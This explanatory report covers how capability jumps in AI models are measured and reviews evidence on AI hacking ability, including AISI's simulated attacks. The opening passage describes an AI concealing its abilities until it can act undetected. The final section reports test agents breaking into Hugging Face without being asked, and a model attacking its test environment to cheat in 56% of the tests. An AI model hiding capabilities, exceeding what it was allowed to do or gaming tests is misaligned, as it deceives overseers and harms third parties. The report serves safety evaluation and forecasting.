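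Even a clear precursor may come too late. Yudkowsky observes that an almost critical nuclear pile existed about an hour before the first critical one. The record in games is mixed. According to MIRI, within a year Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Comparable progress in chess took about 18 years.

The hardest case is an AI that has a reason to hide its abilities. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that could conceal only 95% of what it was doing would expect people to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious. It could act once it was certain of concealing everything. Its ability to hide might have improved smoothly until then, but people watching only its behaviour would have seen no change.

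## What capability scales can show about a jump

To forecast a threshold, researchers need a measure that keeps working as models improve, and a single benchmark rarely does for long. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Two years later, GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2%, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Someone who tracked only MMLU would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

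Researchers have therefore built scales that cover a much wider range of ability. One merges many benchmarks into an index, another measures the length of tasks a model can complete, and a third measures how well a model predicts text. The most recent speed-up appears in 2024 on the first two scales and in 2026 on the third.

### One scale from many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale for comparing models that may never have taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They place models and benchmarks on the same line and predict each score from the distance between them:

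predicted score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a, the benchmark's discrimination, is how sharply scores rise as capability passes D. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a discrimination of 1. A model that scores 88% is about 2 units above the benchmark, since σ(2) is about 0.88, and a model that scores 27% is about 1 unit below it, so the two models are about 3 units apart. If the discrimination were 2, the same scores would put them only about 1.5 units apart. The method therefore has to estimate how sharply each benchmark discriminates as well as how hard it is.

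Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on the benchmarks used for each. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and searched for the capability of each model and the difficulty and discrimination of each benchmark that best reproduced those scores. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The team set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, which gave GPT-5 a capability score of 2.65. Epoch later rescaled the index so that GPT-5 scores 150. A model at 150 is therefore not twice as capable as one at 75, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

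One number per model predicts most results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation. But several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, which suggests that their developer had put more work into coding.

### From points to months

Because the units are arbitrary, a jump is easier to understand as an amount of time. In November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the record had been rising by about 14 points a year:

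(174 − 169) ÷ 14 = 0.36 years, or about four months

Fable 5.2's five-point gain was therefore equal to about four months of ordinary progress. That is above trend only if the previous record was set less than about four months earlier. If it was set one month earlier, for example, the model would be about three months ahead. Epoch judged that Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval spans nearly seven points, or about half a year of progress. Some errors affect all models alike and cancel out in a comparison, but a five-point lead could still be partly noise.

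A change of slope takes longer to establish than a single high score. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect such a change by simulating capabilities that rose steadily until 2027 and then rose twice as fast. They generated benchmark scores from the simulation, estimated capabilities from those scores alone, and fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for record-setting models. The method detected the doubling about three months after it began. Noise in the data affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. With eight times as much noise, detection took about four times as long.

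The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations that people should then investigate by other means.

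Their simulation was also more favorable than real conditions, because its benchmarks got harder at a constant rate, whereas people who design real benchmarks respond to what the latest models can do.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a scale measured in hours. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve:

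P(success) = σ(a × (log h − log t))

Here, t is how long the task takes a person and h is the model's time horizon. The formula is nearly the same as the one behind the ECI, with the logarithm of human working time as the measure of difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty directly by timing people, while the ECI infers it from models' scores.

The table shows the success rates for an invented model with a four-hour horizon, if a is 1 and the logarithms count doublings.

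| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 73% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 27% |
| 16 hours | 12% |

A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours or that people can rely on it for every four-hour job. Someone who needed an 80% success rate from this model would have to limit it to tasks of about an hour and a half.

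Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, but METR's interval for that figure ran from 5 to 66 hours. The bottom of that interval is close to the central estimate for Opus 4.5.

METR responded to the growing horizons with a new version of the test that added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculates from the new version that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. At the faster rate, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than a year of progress, so the model's horizon alone could not show whether it was ahead of or behind the trend.

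Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A test can measure a model's ability precisely only if it includes enough tasks the model sometimes fails, and those tasks now take skilled people a very long time.

A chart of the ECI looks like a steady climb, while a chart of time horizons in hours curves sharply upward. The difference is mostly a matter of units. Ho and colleagues found that a simple formula predicts a model's horizon, in minutes, from its capability on their original scale:

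time horizon ≈ exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The predicted horizon doubles with each 0.19-unit increase in capability, so a straight line on the capability chart becomes an exponential curve on the horizon chart. The formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

### Order without distance

Gregory Lewis thinks neither chart shows how fast AI is improving. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), he argues that these scales rank models well but are bad at measuring the distances between them. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would say 50% better. Claims that AI is accelerating, or that a new model is a big leap, depend on the distances between models.

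A test score may not be proportional to what the test measures, and what the test measures may not be proportional to the ability people care about. Sprinting has neither problem, since someone who takes twice as long to run 100 metres is about half as fast. Football has both problems, because researchers can time a player's runs, but being a better footballer is not the same as running faster, and there is no unit for measuring the gap between Zinedine Zidane and an average professional.

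Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, a gain of 426 minutes. That is about 1.3 doublings, or roughly five months of progress at the recent rate. Lewis shows that if we took minutes literally as the unit of capability, this one version update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

He suspects that the exponential curve comes partly from how people work. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need may grow exponentially, so a model that improved steadily would complete exponentially longer tasks. The length of a task also depends on who does it. On tasks taken from its own code, METR found that its engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had hired to be timed.

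His objection to the ECI begins with the logistic curve. The curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% two, but other curves fit the data just as well. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it explained 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. The choice of curve matters most near the ends of the scale. A rise from 88% to 98% is almost as large as a rise from 50% to 88% on the logistic curve, but only about a quarter as large on the straight line.

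Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem overall, because a simple ranking of the models correlates at about 0.97 with their ECI scores. He worries more that people design benchmarks around current models. A useful new benchmark separates today's best models from one another and from the next few releases. If new benchmarks cover a narrower range of difficulty than old ones, a small improvement in a model will raise its score by a large amount.

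The ECI's formula is supposed to handle this by giving such benchmarks a higher discrimination. But this works only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis doubts that real benchmarks do. Without that assumption, the scores still determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

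The dispute has a practical test case in an acceleration that Ho and colleagues found. Capabilities rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast and just short of the doubling they had chosen as their threshold. Epoch found a similar change on the published index, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the question more carefully, using the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The team fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated this. Testing predictions this way guards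 against choosing a complicated curve only because it fits past data.

Epoch found that a single straight line fit worse than accelerating curves on three of the four measures. Two lines fit best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump above the trend and a slope two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not say exactly how fast progress had become.

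Lewis argues that two of the measures that agree may share a flaw, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. He calculated that these benchmarks distinguish stronger models from weaker ones about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older benchmarks do. The tests may therefore have shifted toward reasoning models' strengths just as those models came out.

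METR also combined two main kinds of task. About a quarter were very short software actions, and most of the rest were longer projects. A project resembles a chain of short actions, so by the p^n formula a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing the project. Models' total scores began to rise faster at about 25%, when models could already do most of the short actions and were starting to complete projects. Scores could speed up in this way even if models were improving at a constant rate.

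Lewis also found that better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon under METR's method. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes reduces its estimate by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and drops below 50% at a shorter task length. This is good evidence that one curve does not fit both short and long tasks. It is much weaker evidence that the 2024 acceleration was an illusion, because a poorly fitting curve can still track a real change.

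Lewis says his explanation is "far from conclusive." Sharper benchmarks might simply have measured a real acceleration more accurately. He did not recalculate the index using only older or only newer benchmarks, partly because the results would have been very noisy. Some readers agreed with his essay, and one wrote that practically everyone who works on these measures shares his view of them. Another argued that the ECI and time horizons express the same progress in different units. Lewis accepts this, but it does not settle whether both show the same acceleration.

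WeirdML, the one measure with no acceleration, fits both accounts. Lewis regards it as a rough control, since it is a single benchmark with low discrimination and does not combine old and new tests. Epoch points out that it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained models for. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

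The April 2024 date may be too early because it comes from a line with only one bend. If progress jumped in the autumn and then continued at a steeper rate, an unbroken line would have to steepen before the jump to reach the new level. This could explain why the date falls several months before reasoning models became common, which at first seems awkward for both sides.

Epoch's conclusion seems more likely for mathematics and programming, where models began training in a new way and several kinds of curve show the same acceleration. It is less certain in other fields. Epoch notes that computers can easily check answers in mathematics and programming, which suits both to reinforcement learning, and that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. To rule out a change in the tests as the cause of an apparent acceleration, researchers could run models from before and after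 2024 on one fixed set of tasks, with many tasks at every level of difficulty.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that avoids tests of useful work altogether. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it was not trained on. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the pretraining loss:

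log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76, so the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki says the model that scored 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics one after another.

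He wants developers to agree on a level they will not go beyond until they can monitor and understand models better. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also writes that no one could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at the earlier levels. People might therefore be able to tell from perplexity that a first success is likely, but not whether to prepare for it in mathematics, hacking or something nobody has tested.

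The most serious objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing its own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not capture reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

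| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well but are up to 22 points apart on the index. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. (Anthropic calculates these scores with its own version of the ECI. *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the group, explains that this version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's.)

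This explains why the scales disagree about dates. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onward. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, reasoning models improved sharply without getting much better at predicting text. The flat stretch on the perplexity curve is therefore consistent with the acceleration Epoch measured, and the fall in perplexity in 2026 is a separate change caused by better pretraining. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

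Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and a model trained on more code would have an advantage. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. Google DeepMind researchers say in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low score does not prove a model's answers are accurate.

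The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, also affects log-perplexity. Suppose two models predict the same 100-byte passage equally well, each with a total error of 25, but one divides it into 25 tokens and the other into 20. The first model has a log-perplexity of 1.00 and the second 1.25. Dividing the error by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes this difference, and both models score about 0.36 bits per byte.

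Microsoft has suggested that developers use bits per byte. It could compare one of its models directly with OpenAI's, at 0.819, because it uses the same tokenizer and had the same test data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI use different data and units, so people can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights.

Some text is inherently unpredictable, so a language model's loss can never reach zero, but nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects perplexity to improve more slowly near that floor, even as each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. If that happens, a real jump in capability could look like a slowdown when measured by perplexity.

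### Which step changes the scales can detect

A general scale is best at detecting an above-trend jump that affects many skills. Comparing a new model with one released a few months earlier doesn't require much confidence that equal distances on the scale represent equal differences in ability, since a gradual distortion hardly matters over so short a range. A change of slope is harder to establish because it requires comparing progress at different levels of ability, often years apart. If part of the scale is stretched, the slope can appear to change even when the rate of progress hasn't.

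These scales mostly don't capture first successes. A model with a 12-hour horizon and the same curve as in the earlier table would have a predicted success rate of only 1.8% on a task that takes a person 192 hours. In 50 independent attempts, though, it would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who could keep trying might care much more about that chance than about the model's horizon.

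The scales are also a poor guide to real-world change. Lewis notes that some software engineers told him they no longer write code by hand, yet the models that led to this change stayed on the existing trend in time horizons.

The general index is least useful for detecting a large gain in one field, which is the kind of jump the sufficiency claim concerns. Suppose a model made a year's progress on one of 40 equally weighted benchmarks and none on the others. The index would rise by about a third of a point, or nine days of ordinary progress. To notice such a jump, people need a scale for the field itself, such as Epoch's separate hacking index.

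## Hacking: a measured jump and its consequences

Epoch AI built its hacking index to settle an argument about one model, Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it called the model's hacking skill a leap and did not release it to the public. Skeptics thought the company was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many of the same tests, and that its launch had not caused a disaster.

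Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, using a version of the method behind the general index. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5). Neither interval includes zero, so both models look like above-trend jumps. The gap between them is less certain because the intervals overlap.

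Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from a few tests. Two of them, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, measure how well a model can exploit known flaws, and another is Anthropic's own. The rest of the evidence comes from simulated attacks that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test leading models.

### Simulated attacks

AISI's first simulated attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and ends in full control of a small company's network. The institute estimates a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. A harder simulation, Cooling Tower, involves industrial control systems. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports AISI's first results, and the institute later added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

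| Model | Average steps in The Last Ones | Full completions of The Last Ones | Full completions of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The average of 22 steps is a little misleading. The ten attempts total about 220 steps, and the three complete attempts account for 96 of them, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, hardly further than Opus 4.6 got. Mythos Preview seems to have got past some obstacle in a minority of attempts and then completed the remaining steps.

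The improvement from three completions to six is weaker evidence than it looks, because two models with the same 45% success rate would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time if they made ten attempts each. Completing Cooling Tower is clearer evidence, because no model had done so before.

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, but it requires an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

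Nobody could say how far above, because AISI did not have enough hard tasks. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The estimates of how long the tasks take people were also rough, because AISI had timed people on little more than a third of them.

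The doubling time before Mythos Preview was fairly robust, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. In the spring of 2026, though, AISI could not tell whether the two new models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Why skeptics saw no jump

The skeptics had good evidence, but much of it concerned an early version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners never used. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found the two models at a similar level. AISI's comparison used that early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version under the same name, and the last row of the table shows the stronger version's results.

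Many of the early comparisons also relied on nearly saturated tests. The highest possible score on a hacking test can be well below 100%, because some tasks are impossible or badly described. Epoch AI treated 95% as the maximum on the CyberGym test and thought even that was probably too high. On ExploitGym it used 65%, because the designers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws could produce the required result.

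Researchers found the gap between GPT-5.5 and the stronger version of Mythos Preview only when they ran newer tests on which scores were not already close to the maximum. The skeptics had wrongly concluded that there was little difference between the models because the available scores showed little.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then develop an exploit, a working way to use that flaw. Epoch considers Mythos Preview a clear jump in developing exploits. Epoch is much less sure about finding flaws, because no benchmark of that skill had room left to show improvement.

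The real-world figures look dramatic at first. Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations published, all of them users of Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in credits for running its models, so the search itself had become much larger:

flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

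May's count was about 3.6 times the baseline. Flaws per dollar would have risen by only about 20% if spending had tripled, and would have fallen by about 10% if it had quadrupled. Without spending figures, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from a bigger budget.

The strongest grounds for skepticism come from curl, a data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools to check its code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced kinds of problems than earlier tools had. This result is useful, but curl resembles a saturated benchmark. If earlier tools had already found nearly everything, a slightly better model and a far better one would both find almost nothing.

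AISLE, a security startup, reported that some small models that anyone can download could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognizing a known flaw may be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so this doesn't show that the small models would have found the flaws by themselves. It does suggest that many people searching in parallel with weaker models could get some of the same results.

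Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, which is mostly a claim about speed and volume.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a more controlled comparison that the security firm XBOW made with a team of ten experts. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. XBOW scored models by the ratio of flaws found to flaws missed, which was about 11 for Mythos Preview and about 7.5 for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's ratio is almost 50% higher, but the shares of flaws the two models found are closer, at about 92% and 88%.

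XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. In June, the startup depthfirst spent about $1,000 on an AI search of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, and reported 21 previously unknown flaws. Mythos Preview had earlier found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg at roughly ten times the cost. The two searches had different aims, so they are a poor basis for ranking the systems, but they show that finding old, serious flaws did not require Mythos Preview.

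Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. These improvements can still matter a great deal where human review is the bottleneck. The jump was real in exploit development but may have been modest in finding flaws.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Five months later, on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that a model called Astra had passed the highest hacking threshold in the company's safety framework. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had warned on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule this out. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in hacking.

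A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on well-protected targets.

OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, where it scored 100%. The flaws in that test were public, so Astra might have learned about some of them in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

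The new flaws may have been harder, so the drop from 100% to 39% does not measure how much Astra had memorized. Comparing models on the recent flaws is more informative. Astra did far better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model from July, while writing much less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

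That is strong evidence of ability on two difficult targets, but weaker evidence of ability on "many" critical systems, the word in OpenAI's definition. A company doesn't need certainty to add safeguards, but the label should not be taken to mean that Astra had defeated well-protected systems of every kind.

An outside test also showed a large gain with clear limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares how well Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

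| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels evidently didn't match how hard the challenges were for the model. Astra's improvement is large at all three lower levels. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, which is one reason to be careful about calling Astra better than the best human hackers.

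### A network with no planted way in

The best evidence for OpenAI's second condition came on December 1, when AISI published results from a new simulated network called Zero Energy. AISI built the network with a security company and consulted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In earlier simulations, AISI had deliberately left a route for an attacker to find, but this time it left none. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

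In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that a model will always succeed, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of such a run.

The change from complete failure to complete success is partly due to the scoring. Zero Energy counts only finished attacks, and AISI thinks Sol might have finished one with more time or different instructions. On Irregular's hard challenges, the same change of model raised the success rate from 17% to 39%. Both results can be accurate, because gains in reliability at each step compound over a long attack.

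Cost also fell. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The five hours cited in many headlines was the time of the fastest attempt.

Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with five months of human work. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), people spent the five months building the network, not attacking it. The contrast therefore doesn't show how Astra compares with expert human attackers.

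The test was easier than a real attack in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

On the other hand, the network was small and had no ordinary users, whose mistakes often help attackers. AISI regards the results as a minimum, since more money, better tools or a human partner could improve them. It also saw the Astra models do original research, which it had not seen in earlier simulations. The models tested their own ideas and built tools when existing ones failed.

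The NCSC gave its response a strong title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The success on Zero Energy was the first time a model had broken into a network like it. The agency thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some UK company networks by themselves. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's deputy technology chief as saying the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organization. They also don't show whether a model could go unnoticed by a competent security team.

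AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so it doesn't know whether Anthropic's would also succeed. But its forecasts have been too low several times in a row, and it sees no sign that progress is slowing. This makes the "isolated jump" reading of Mythos Preview less plausible than it was in May.

### More attacks, mostly of familiar kinds

On November 24, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in real-world attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it had seen no new kinds of weakness and thought good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

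The attackers mostly combined freely available attack software with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with model access that resellers had obtained illegally. Most did not use Mythos Preview or an unrestricted Astra, so the rise is poor evidence of what criminals would do with the best models.

It is better evidence of how long restricting access helps. AISI estimates that open models are four to six months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months among models released between January and September 2025. Adding four to six months to April 2026 gives August to October, which is about when the rise began. The timing is suggestive, though better attack software might explain the rise without any change in the models.

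The number of recorded software flaws has grown even faster. By mid-November 2026, organizations had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI research, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), a French news report. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that has stayed steady.

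The share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady, but there are now many more flaws. If the number of flaws doubles and attackers still exploit 1.4% of them, the number they exploit doubles too. Three organizations keep counts that allow a comparison with 2025.

| Measure | Who counts it | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | VulnCheck | Under half the 2026 total | Over 100,000 |
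| Flaws confirmed as exploited | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 245 | 283 |
| Flaws exploited before a fix existed | Google | 8 a month | 11 a month |
| Median time from publication to first exploitation | VulnCheck | 120 days | 80 days (first half) |

The CISA figures in NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) rose by only 16%, with part of the year still to come. Google's monthly figures in AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* rose by about 38%, with a peak of 22 in August. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026) cites another Google figure, which shows exploitation growing by almost 100%. The true increase is uncertain because these counts follow different rules and evidence of an attack often appears months later. All of the counts rose, but none nearly as fast as the most alarming predictions implied.

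Defenders have so far gained at least as much as attackers from AI's ability to find flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws discovered by AI as of July. By the end of October, Microsoft had fixed 4,265 flaws that require users to install an update, compared with 1,209 in all of 2025. But a fix protects only the devices that install it, and attackers can learn from it where the flaw was. An NCSC technology chief expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defenses are not yet reliable enough.

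The PHP flaws show how narrow the margin can be. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, and two critical flaws had been in its core for more than a decade. The security firm Calif found them in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, found them independently a few days later with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. PHP's developers released emergency fixes in October. According to AI Central, Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak considered the flaws the most severe that AI had discovered so far.

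If two teams found the same flaws within days, criminals could have found them too. And GPT-5.6 Sol was not exceptional at hacking by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI had rated it below Critical, and it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A model below the highest threshold can still find a flaw that affects most of the web, so it is risky to treat all such models as safe.

Engadget reports that some online services of the UK's benefits department were down for days after an AI-powered hack. IT Pro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC handled 80 nationally significant attacks of all kinds in the year to August 2026, and expects hostile states to make repeated AI-powered attacks on UK infrastructure within two years. That count ended just before AI-assisted attacks began to rise, so it doesn't measure the increase.

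### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though no one had asked them to. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists the break-in among several recent incidents in which AI systems hacked without approval, although they had been told only to complete a security test.

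OpenAI paused some of its largest training runs for two weeks to improve its controls, and held others back for longer. It says that Astra took no part in the break-in, and that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the agents escaped because the company tested them with weaker safeguards than it used on those products.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would behave the same way by giving it very hard or impossible tasks from the same benchmark, along with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests that instructed it to develop exploits, while Astra never tried.

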